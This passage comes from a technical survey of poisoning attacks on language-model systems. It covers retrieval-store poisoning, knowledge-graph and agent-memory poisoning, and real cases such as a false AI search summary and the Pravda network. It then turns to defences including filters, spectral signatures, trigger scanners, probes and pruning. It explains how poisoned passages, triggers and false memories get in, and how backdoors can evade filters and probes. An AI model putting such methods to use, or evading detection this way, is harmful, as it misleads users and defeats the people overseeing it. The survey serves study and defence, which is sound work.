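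Getting poisoned passages retrieved is not enough to make a model give a chosen answer. When Zou and colleagues tested Zhong's method, its passages made up 97–100% of the retrieved passages, but the models gave the attacker's answer only 1–3% of the time. That rate does not capture the harm of a general attack. If meaningless text fills the context, the model loses the genuine passages it needs, and its answers may get worse without matching a particular falsehood. Zou and colleagues did not report how much accuracy fell.

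Other attacks are meant to stop a system from answering. Shafran and colleagues call their poisoned texts blocker documents, because a model that receives one declines to answer the question. Such a document affects only questions for which the system retrieves it, so shutting down a whole service would take many documents or a few that rank highly for almost every question. Developers often tell a model to reply "I don't know" when the passages do not contain the answer, as Zou and colleagues did in their tests. A user who receives that reply cannot tell whether the store lacks the information or an attacker has blocked it.

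*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can control the answer to any question. The attacker adds a handful of poisoned passages about one subject, then attaches text to every user's query to steer the search towards them. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on average across eight language models. But the attacker has to alter queries before they reach the system, for example through a compromised browser plugin, so the result does not apply to an outsider who can only add documents.

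The PoisonedRAG attacker has to know the question in advance, but many newer attacks do not require this. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 31 described attacks with a broader aim, such as influencing answers to questions the attacker could not foresee or extracting unknown documents from a store.

### How poisoned documents get into a store

All these attacks require the attacker to add text to something the system searches. On the public web, that can be as easy as publishing a page. A chatbot with web search may repeat the page's claims within a day, as happened with the hot-dog ranking.

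The attacker does not need a website. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports on a study in which researchers added promotional sentences to copies of Reddit comments. After they added a restaurant recommendation to a comment about food in Austin, a language model recommended the restaurant and linked to the Reddit post. Because the researchers did not post on the live site, they did not test whether moderators would have removed the additions or whether a real search engine would have ranked the comments as highly.

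Attackers could also edit shared wikis, and Zou and colleagues suggest Wikipedia as a target. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance of getting into a Wikipedia snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 15 edits, on average, to get one poisoned article into a store built from the snapshot, or about 77 to get five. The number could be lower, because systems cut articles into short passages and a single long edit might supply several of them. A false edit might last much longer on a company's internal wiki, where fewer people watch for vandalism.

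Private stores often include text from outsiders too. tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026) lists helpdesk tickets, wiki edits, customer feedback and shared notes as entry points. A customer who opens a support ticket could add a passage to the store that answers other customers' questions. If a company's assistant searches employees' mailboxes, anyone who can email an employee can add a document. File uploads carry the same risk when the system lets other users search them.

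An insider, or someone who has broken into the program that imports documents, can add text directly. The damage any of these people can do depends on how the store is divided, because a poisoned upload that only its owner can search harms nobody else.

### The false report of Donald Trump's death

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo showed users AI-generated search summaries with the false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to a coordinated attack by opponents of AI and partly to the model combining several sources poorly. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that makes up false stories for AI systems to repeat, had made Vance's supposed death a running joke. One of their posts dated Trump's death to June 7.

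The evidence points to retrieval as the source of DuckDuckGo's false answer, although AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes the company's model as having "absorbed and regurgitated" the story, which suggests that it learned the claim in training. According to DuckDuckGo, its Search Assist feature scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them, with links to one or two sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the false answer cited a made-up news article and an unrelated ABC News report.

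The timing also fits retrieval rather than training, as it did with the hot-dog ranking. The summary repeated a story about June 7, and Dellinger reported the error on June 25. DuckDuckGo's suppliers, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, would have had less than three weeks to train a model on the story and release it. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it corrected the answer without waiting for a new model.

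A false story like this one may have few pages contradicting it. News sites rarely publish articles saying that a president is still alive, so a search about the president's death will favour pages that report the death. The posts were obvious jokes to anyone who saw them in the group, and Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because its content was clearly satire. But a program given one extracted passage may not have the surrounding posts that make this clear.

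Even if Search Assist is corrected, the same posts could still enter training sets later, because AI companies use a great deal of text from Reddit.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that about a third of the time, ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by the network. Because the sites publish millions of articles but attract few human readers, some researchers concluded that the sites were meant for AI systems. They called the practice "LLM grooming", a term that implies models absorbed the claims during training.

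Researchers disputed this in a study published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. They argued that the chatbots retrieved Pravda pages because their searches found little else. The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so the gap between a third and 5% does not show that the problem shrank.

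Neither percentage is enough to determine whether the chatbots retrieved the claims or learned them in training. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved it, but the model might have learned the same claim earlier. An answer without a link could come from either source. Models could in principle learn such claims in training, since Graf and colleagues changed models' preferences by adding biased comments to their pretraining data, though clean fine-tuning removed much of the effect. As with the invented disease bixonimania, researchers could separate the two explanations by asking again with search switched off. They could also compare models trained before and after the network began publishing. The source matters because removing the network's sites from search results would not correct a model that had learned the claims.

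Later tests of propaganda from several countries also suggest that the design of the search feature matters. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI-written search summaries failed to challenge false narratives more often than ordinary search results did, while chatbots failed no more often than ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results. After NPR shared the queries on which Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

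## How long poison lasts in retrieval stores and agent memories

A developer cannot delete poison from a single location in a model's weights, and later training may or may not weaken it. Poison in a retrieval store takes effect as soon as the system indexes it, and repeated use does not weaken it. Ordinary similarity search does not factor in age, so a poisoned passage that has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a question today will have the same score in three years if the passage, the question and the embedding model stay the same. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes how outdated documents left in a store can override answers that a model would otherwise get right. In tests on law and medicine, factoring correct dates into the ranking reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points.

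Unless better-matching passages displace it, a poisoned passage keeps affecting answers until every copy that the system can search is gone.

### What remains after someone deletes the original

Suppose a company's support assistant searches an internal wiki, and an attacker edits a page to say that customers can return a product within 90 days instead of 30. The import program then adds the page to the retrieval store. Two months later, an employee notices the error and deletes the wiki page. The table lists what could remain after the deletion.

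| What remains | How it can affect later answers |
|---|---|
| Passages and embeddings | The store has its own copy, which stays searchable until the import program checks for deleted pages. |
| Duplicates | An employee may have pasted the false rule into a training guide or a support ticket that the assistant also searches. |
| Cached answers | Some systems save answers to common questions. They can repeat "90 days" without searching the store at all. |
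| Generated summaries | A program may have used the page to write an overview of the returns policy, then indexed the overview as a new document. |
| Backups | Restoring a backup made before the deletion brings the page back. |
| Copies on other sites | A customer may have posted the assistant's answer on a public forum. If the company's crawler collects that forum, it will import the claim again from a new address. |

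Summaries may be the hardest of these to find, because they can reword the claim without naming the page it came from.

Deleting an embedding from the database may not erase it from the disk either. Many vector databases use an HNSW index, which links each embedding to its near neighbours so that a search can move from one to the next instead of checking them all. Removing an embedding would break some of these links, so the software often just marks it as deleted.

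In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from one such database, ChromaDB. Queries no longer returned the records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. The HNSW index they tested from FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function, so a program that uses it has to rebuild the index or filter out unwanted results itself.

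Their study was about privacy, where a deleted embedding that can be recovered is already a leak. Poison does no harm while queries cannot return it. But queries could return a deleted embedding again if an administrator rebuilt the database from the old index file without the list of deletions.

### Which poison survives a new embedding model

A company that changes its embedding model has to compute new embeddings for every passage, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. The poisoned text stays in the store, but its retrieval scores change.

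Natural text that closely matches the question will probably still rank highly, because the black-box version of PoisonedRAG worked without knowledge of the embedding model.

Poisoned text optimised against one embedding model may not work on another. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the attack by Zhong and colleagues that produces random-looking passages. With 50 poisoned passages among 2.7 million from Wikipedia, at least one reached the top 20 results for 99% of questions on the most vulnerable model. When they tested passages made for one model on a different one, most of the success rates were 0.0%.

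The optimised passages seem to exploit peculiarities of one particular model. In another of the study's tests, their embeddings had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages, which gave them an advantage in a search that ranks by inner product. There is no reason to expect a new model to give the same jumble of words an unusually long embedding.

If the attacker put a backdoor in the embedding model, replacing the model removes the backdoor. Any poisoned passages that the backdoor ranked highly remain in the store, but they may no longer rank highly.

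### How a false claim spreads through a knowledge graph

Some systems reorganise documents before searching them. In GraphRAG, a language model extracts people, places, things and the relations between them from the documents, and combines these into a graph. The system divides the graph into clusters called communities and writes a summary of each. A local search looks for individual items and relations that match a question, while a global search ranks the community summaries.

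This gives some protection against ordinary poisoned passages. A passage that repeats a question and states a false answer has few relations to the rest of the graph, so it tends to form a small, isolated community that searches rarely return.

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) got around this by presenting the false claim as the latest stage of a story that includes true facts. Suppose the store correctly places a company's headquarters in Leeds. The poisoned text might describe an invented reorganisation that ended with a move to York. Because the text also mentions the company and Leeds, the system attaches the false claim to the community that already contains them. The table shows the average attack success rate over three sets of questions.

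| Attack | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 54.1% | 18.7% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 72.2% | 31.7% |

KEPo had no advantage in ordinary RAG, where the model reads the poisoned passage directly. Global search was harder to poison because a short text is only a small part of what a community summary covers. On one of the three question sets, KEPo succeeded in only 10.3% of global searches, about the same as CorruptRAG.

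Much of the effect came from the invented history. In LightRAG, a simpler graph system, removing the invented steps before and after the true fact cut the success rate in local search from 63.3% to 36.6% on one question set.

The researchers did not test what happens when someone deletes the poisoned document. By then, the claim is also in the extracted relations and perhaps in a summary that mixes it with true statements from other documents. Deleting the document would not correct either unless the system also rebuilt the affected part of the graph. To rebuild only that part, the system would need a record of which documents each relation and summary came from.

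### Agents that write their own notes

An agent's long-term memory is a retrieval store that the agent, or a program attached to it, writes to during its work. The store holds facts, preferences and records of past tasks, and the agent retrieves the ones relevant to its current task. A malicious instruction on a web page usually loses its effect when the conversation ends, but a false memory can affect what an agent does weeks later (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

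In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who can add records directly to an agent's memory. Each poisoned record pairs a request containing a trigger with a harmful action. They chose triggers that moved the embedding of any request containing them away from ordinary requests and close to the poisoned records. They added 20 records to a driving agent's memory of 23,000, four to a question-answering agent's store of 10,000 and two to a healthcare agent's memory of about 700.

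When a request contained the trigger, the agents retrieved only poisoned records in an average of 81.2% of tests. The attack achieved its final aim, such as making the car crash, in 62.6% of tests. Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of less than one percentage point.

The 62.6% may include failures that the attack did not cause. In one set of healthcare tests, the agent took the planted action in only 7.7% of the cases where it had retrieved the poison, yet the attack counted as successful in 68.9% of tests. Without an attack, that agent handled only about a third of requests correctly, so many of the failures counted as successful attacks might have happened anyway.

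The triggers also worked with other embedding models, especially those trained in a similar way. This differs from Li and colleagues' finding, possibly because the same trigger appears in both the stored record and the user's request, so the two stay similar under a new model.

If users share one memory, an attacker may not need direct access to it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates MINJA, an attack that plants records by sending an agent requests, as any user could. The attacker adds a false explanation to each request, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent accepts this and saves its reasoning as a record of the task. The attacker gradually shortens the explanation in later versions of the request, so the saved requests come to look ordinary. When someone else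 asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records as examples and looks up the wrong person.

Across three kinds of agent, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a malicious record. The attack then succeeded on 76.8% of other requests that mentioned the targeted patient, drug, product or term. On the healthcare agent, the attack worked with all six embedding models tested, as expected for poison written in natural language.

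More use by other people could weaken the attack. On one hospital dataset, increasing ordinary requests from 25 to 100 lowered the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the malicious records are harder to retrieve there because requests about different patients are short and similar. On the two other datasets they tested, the rate stayed above 80%.

Giving each user a separate memory prevents this kind of attack between accounts, but assistants also read documents that other people wrote. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) added text to documents such as news articles and code to make an assistant save false memories about its user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of these memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change how it acted as an agent.

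In tests where a separate program managed the memories, 41.0–73.9% of attacks succeeded in full, from the assistant reading the document to its behaviour changing in a later conversation. Design choices probably explain some of the variation between systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and found an average success rate of 50.46%, with higher rates for agents that read and wrote memory more readily.

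### How false memories multiply and fade

If an agent retrieves a false preference from memory and acts on it, its record of that task may repeat the preference, creating another false entry. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured this in five memory systems. They poisoned one piece of information that the agent read during its first task, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks.

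The table's first two columns of figures come from tests with one kind of task, such as banking, and with poison that the researchers had optimised for each memory system. A "later copy" is a poisoned entry that the system wrote after the first task. The last column comes from tests with mixed tasks, in which the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations when the poison arrived.

| Memory system | Later tasks on which the attack succeeded | Poisoned retrievals that included a later copy | Later tasks on which it succeeded, with a full memory |
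|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 62.8% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 37.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 46.1% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 52.3% | 5.3% |

Deleting only the original entry would have left the later copies in place. These can be difficult to find because memory programs often summarise or rewrite what they save. As *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a poisoned memory need not repeat the original text as long as it keeps the part of the meaning the attack needs.

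The low rates in the last column are partly due to ordinary notes competing with the poison for retrieval. In A-MEM and Memora, filling the memory beforehand reduced the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved poison by more than 30 percentage points, compared with mixed tasks and an empty memory. When the agent did retrieve poison, the attack succeeded about as often as with an empty memory.

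Even a low success rate per task can add up over a long series of tasks. With Memora and a full memory, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

Poison also became less effective in four of the five systems as the agent completed more tasks. When the memory started out empty, the attack success rate on mixed tasks in these systems was lower after 30 tasks than in the first ten. In the fifth system, Letta, it stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta keeps some notes permanently in the agent's prompt, so the agent sees them even if a search would rank other notes higher.

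### Companies that try to plant memories

Businesses are already trying to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in emails over 60 days and found 50 different prompts intended to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

The companies typically hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Tools for adding such buttons to a website are freely available.

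These figures count attempts, and Microsoft notes that the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but a person who clicked a summary button weeks ago has little reason to check.

### From a store into a model's weights

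Poison in a store could also end up in a model's weights. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on logs of its earlier conversations, and those logs include any false answers the model gave because of poisoned passages. This possible route is inferred from what researchers know about each step.

Suppose 2,000 customers ask the support assistant about returns before anyone notices the false wiki page, and the assistant tells 1,800 of them that they have 90 days. If the company later fine-tunes the model on a random tenth of its logs, the training data will include about 180 false answers. Choosing only conversations that customers rated highly might make this worse, since customers are likely to be pleased with a generous returns policy.

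That could be enough, since small models learned a backdoor from 150 examples in the distillation experiments by Sumit and colleagues. A false fact might need more, especially if other training examples give the correct rule.

The result would also depend on whether the company keeps the retrieved passage in each training example. If it does, the model can predict "90 days" by copying from the passage, which makes learning the claim less necessary. The model has to store the claim in its weights to predict the answer if the company keeps only the question and the answer.

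After the company cleaned the store, the assistant might answer correctly whenever a search returned the genuine policy but still say "90 days" when it found nothing relevant.

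## Detecting and removing poison in training data and trained models

Poison is easiest to remove before training, when a developer can delete a document without changing any weights. After training, the developer first has to find out whether the model is poisoned and, if it is, repair it or train it again.

### Checking where the data came from

Provenance is a record of where each item came from, who changed it and when. A developer can use it to exclude sources that strangers can edit. If an account or website later turns out to be malicious, the developer can find and delete everything else that came from it. The record does not show whether a text is true or harmless.

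Some image datasets now publish cryptographic hashes of their images, so developers can reject images that an attacker has swapped after buying an expired domain. Hashes don't help if an image was already poisoned when the dataset's compilers computed its hash. Checking hashes also excludes images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized, so developers lose some good data.

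Delaying a snapshot gives moderators time to undo malicious edits before they enter a training set. Based on the reversion times that Carlini and colleagues measured, leaving out edits less than an hour old would exclude about two-thirds of the vandalism that Wikipedia's editors eventually revert. A delay doesn't help if nobody notices a false edit or moderates the website.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a page, so an attacker can evade it by writing 250 different pages. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used each contained different random tokens, so a search for exact copies would have missed them all. A quality filter would be more likely to catch them, because gibberish doesn't look like normal prose. Plausible lies and code that works but has faults are harder to filter out, as the tests of web comments and Poison Fountain showed.

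### How much poison a filter can miss

An imperfect filter still helps against a general attack, because removing 90% of the poison reduces the damage. Filtering against a backdoor is closer to all or nothing, because the attack works only if enough poisoned documents remain. In the pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not.

If an attacker gets 250 documents into the raw data, a filter has to catch 150, or 60%, to leave only 100. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. With 2,500 documents, the filter would have to catch 96% to leave 100, and with 25,000 it would have to catch 99.6%.

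Such a filter will also flag many clean documents. The largest model in those experiments trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 1.55 million. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 6,200 would be poisoned. A developer could discard all the flagged documents, since web text is plentiful, but people could not realistically read them all to check for an attack.

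### Removing outliers

Many filters look for unusual examples, such as those far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours or hard for a model to fit. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents general attacks that get past all three kinds of filter.

An attacker can evade a filter based on nearest-neighbour distance by placing poisoned examples close to one another. Suppose a filter rejects any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is more than 1 unit away. It will reject a single poisoned example 10 units from the clean data, but accept six at the same spot, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. Deduplication would remove exact copies, but the attacker could vary them slightly.

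An attacker can write a filter's rules into the optimisation problem that generates the poison, so that it searches only for poison the filter will accept. In tests, adding 3% poison made this way raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The same filters stopped older attacks that did not take them into account. A filter's success against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work against an attacker who has studied it.

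### Spectral signatures

Poison that looks ordinary in the raw data may stand out inside a trained network. If an attacker puts a small mark on a picture of an aeroplane and labels it "bird", the network has to respond strongly to the mark to get the label right. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this response to find the poisoned images:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
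2. Take all the images with one label and record each image's features from a late layer of the network.
3. Calculate the average of these features and subtract it from each image's features.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting points vary most.
5. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected.
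7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose the features of clean birds have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the images labelled "bird" are poison centred 12 units away. The variance in the direction of the poison is then about 7.8, compared with 1 in other directions, so step 4 finds that direction. The overall average lies 0.6 units from the centre of the clean birds, so an image at that centre scores 0.36, while one at the centre of the poison scores about 130.

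Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark. In their main results, the backdoor worked on 74–99.9% of marked test images before the clean-up. Networks retrained after the clean-up gave the attacker's label at most one percentage point more often than a network trained without poison. In the hardest case, the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to restore the backdoor, and its success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%, although the method deletes at least 125 clean images from a class when it is set up for an expected 250 poisoned ones.

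The method did not work on raw pixels because they vary too much. Techniques borrowed from work on general attacks did not reliably find the backdoor images either.

Rare poison is harder to find because it adds less to the variance. The mathematical guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved requires:

squared distance between poison and clean centres ≥ 6 × variance ÷ poison rate

To meet this condition, the two centres must be about 11 standard deviations apart at a poison rate of 5%, about 24 at 1%, and about 1,900 for 250 documents among 155 million. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a 1% rate was enough for backdoors in code models to work every time. The method can succeed without meeting the condition, but it is unlikely to find a few hundred documents in a pretraining set. Ordinary text also has no labels to group it by.

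### Training many models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that works without detecting poison. A hash function assigns each training example to one of many parts according to the example's content. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every input. Each poisoned example an attacker adds falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

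Suppose 1,000 models classify a photograph, with 620 voting for "dog" and 380 for "fish". A corrupted part can at worst move one vote from "dog" to "fish", which cuts the lead of 240 by two. After 119 such changes, "dog" still wins by 501 to 499. The 120th would produce a tie. Up to 119 corrupted parts therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the poison contains. In general:

guaranteed number of parts = largest whole number below (votes for first place − votes for second place) ÷ 2

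The guarantee covers general and targeted attacks, but it must be calculated separately for each input. An attacker with 250 poisoned examples could reach 250 parts, so the vote would need to be at least 751 to 249 to be safe. Changing an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two parts.

In practice, the protection may be better than the guarantee, which assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. If a backdoor takes more than 100 examples to plant, 250 spread over 1,000 parts would probably corrupt none of the models. An attacker who knew the hash function could place all 250 in one part, but would then control only one model's vote.

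The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result used 50 models trained on 1,000 images each, and their combined vote was right only about 70% of the time. Training may take no more compute than usual, since the models split one dataset between them, but every input has to go through all of them.

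Language models make these problems worse. If 260 billion training tokens were divided into 1,000 parts, each model would get 260 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 13 million weights, while the full dataset could train one with 13 billion. The models would also rarely write the same answer. They could vote on one word at a time, but many words are often acceptable, so the most popular word would often have only a small lead. If the top two words had 210 and 200 votes, the guarantee would cover only four corrupted parts.

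### Testing a finished model

Ordinary accuracy tests, which require only the ability to send the model prompts, reveal most successful general attacks. Detecting bias on a particular topic takes a more specific test, such as asking the same question about two rival companies and comparing the answers, so the tester has to think of the topic first.

Ordinary prompts are unlikely to set off a backdoor. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 100,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers with access to the model's weights can search for a backdoor more directly.

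### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger from the trained model. This is practical for an image classifier with ten classes, because the defender can search, one class at a time, for a small pattern that makes the model put every image in that class. The search is far larger for a language model, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token sequences.

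*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), narrowed the search for triggers by making models repeat their own training data. The study's scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often responded with examples of the poison, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most often and splits them into possible triggers.

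To test a candidate, the scanner puts it in front of ordinary questions. When the candidate is the real trigger, the model tends to process it separately from the question, become more certain about its next words and give an answer it would not normally give. The scanner combines these signs into one score:

score = average of (γ × attention from the question to the candidate + δ × uncertainty + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer)

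The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign, and a lower score is more suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to give one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But with so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The table compares its detection rates with those of two earlier scanners on four families of backdoored models.

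| Scanner | What it assumes | Gemma, 270 million weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Phi-4-mini | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The response is fixed | Did not finish in 24 hours | 43% | 92% | 77% |
| ICLScan | The response is known | 67% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Microsoft's scanner | Neither trigger nor response is known | 83% | 67% | 100% | 83% |

The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six other models that had learned to write insecure code, and one of those triggers did not resemble the original.

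For those six models, the last step used a program that looks for security flaws in code. A defender who did not suspect insecure code might not have run that program, so using the scanner still depends somewhat on guessing what the backdoor does. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the researchers had planted nearly all of them. A model may not repeat 250 documents from pretraining as readily as fine-tuning data, especially after clean post-training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model offered only through an online service.

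Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. The test used short texts and a single setting, so Microsoft's wider range of settings might have produced more related texts.

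Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the bad behaviour, and searched the model's internal activity for the conditions that would trigger it. This worked on simple backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

### Probing internal activity

A defender can also try to detect a backdoor when it activates. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2024 for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded the activations for pairs of generic texts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction, and the probe scored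 new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

The probe was trained without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but its AUROC was over 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

Even such an accurate probe could raise many false alarms. Suppose an operator sets it to catch 99% of triggered prompts, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, ten million prompts will include about ten real cases and produce about 100,000 false alarms. The operator could run a second check on the flagged prompts, but could not block them all without annoying users.

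The result may not carry over to other backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) tested probes on models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, with an attacker who controlled the whole training process. Probes trained on examples with and without the trigger separated the two almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.999 on the same measure. Three methods that had no triggered examples scored 0.47, 0.086 and 0.001.

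Parekh counts all three as failures, but a score of 0.001 is very different from guessing. The method with that score looked for prompts whose activations were unusually far from the average, and the triggered prompts were almost always closer to the average than the clean ones. A defender looking for prompts unusually close to the average would have caught nearly all of them. But without any triggered examples, the defender could not have known whether to look for prompts far from the average or close to it.

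### Clean fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest way to repair a model known to be poisoned is to train it further on clean data. This often reduces general damage, but its effect on backdoors ranges from almost nothing to almost complete removal. Further training can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the examples are harmless, as Li and colleagues found in their survey of fine-tuning security. They also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another.

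Targeted latent adversarial training is a more direct approach. It trains the model to behave well while deliberately disturbing its internal activity in ways that bring out bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without requiring the defender to know the trigger.

Pruning deletes parts of the network. In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean examples through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive and then fine-tunes the rest. The method is based on the idea that some neurons respond only to the trigger, like the filters Gu and colleagues found in their digit classifier. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean data.

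Pruning works poorly when the backdoor is spread across many parts of the network. Parekh disabled the ten most important of a model's 144 attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a text. The attack success rate fell by only 37%, while accuracy on clean questions dropped to 70%.

Defenders can also struggle to tell which parts of a model to delete. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. A defender who deletes the neurons that respond most strongly to a trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

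### Other triggers can still work after a repair

Developers usually judge a repair by whether the known trigger still works. In March 2026, Abad, Franch and colleagues argued in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this test is not enough. A backdoored image classifier moves the features of a triggered image in a certain direction, and other changes to the image may move them the same way.

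To find alternative triggers, the researchers compared the average features of images with and without the original trigger. They then adjusted the pixels of each new image to shift its features in the direction of that difference and make the attacker's label more likely. They tested two existing repairs on classifiers with ten classes, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time. After the first repair, the original triggers worked 8–10% of the time and the alternatives 63–85%. After the second, the original triggers worked 9–21% of the time and the alternatives 74–87%.

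These results may exaggerate how much of the backdoor survived. Small, calculated changes can often fool an unpoisoned classifier, and Abad and colleagues give no success rate for their method on a clean model. The attacker also needs full access to the repaired model and has to calculate a new change for every image, which is much harder than adding the same sticker to every stop sign.

Language models provide simpler evidence that one backdoor can have several triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger, found without any such calculation, also made backdoored models give harmful answers. The Qwen teachers that refused after almost any two-letter string are another example. These models had not been repaired, but the results suggest that a developer should test many variants of the trigger after a repair.

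### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples, using much less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing time used for the original training. None could remove every kind of poison.

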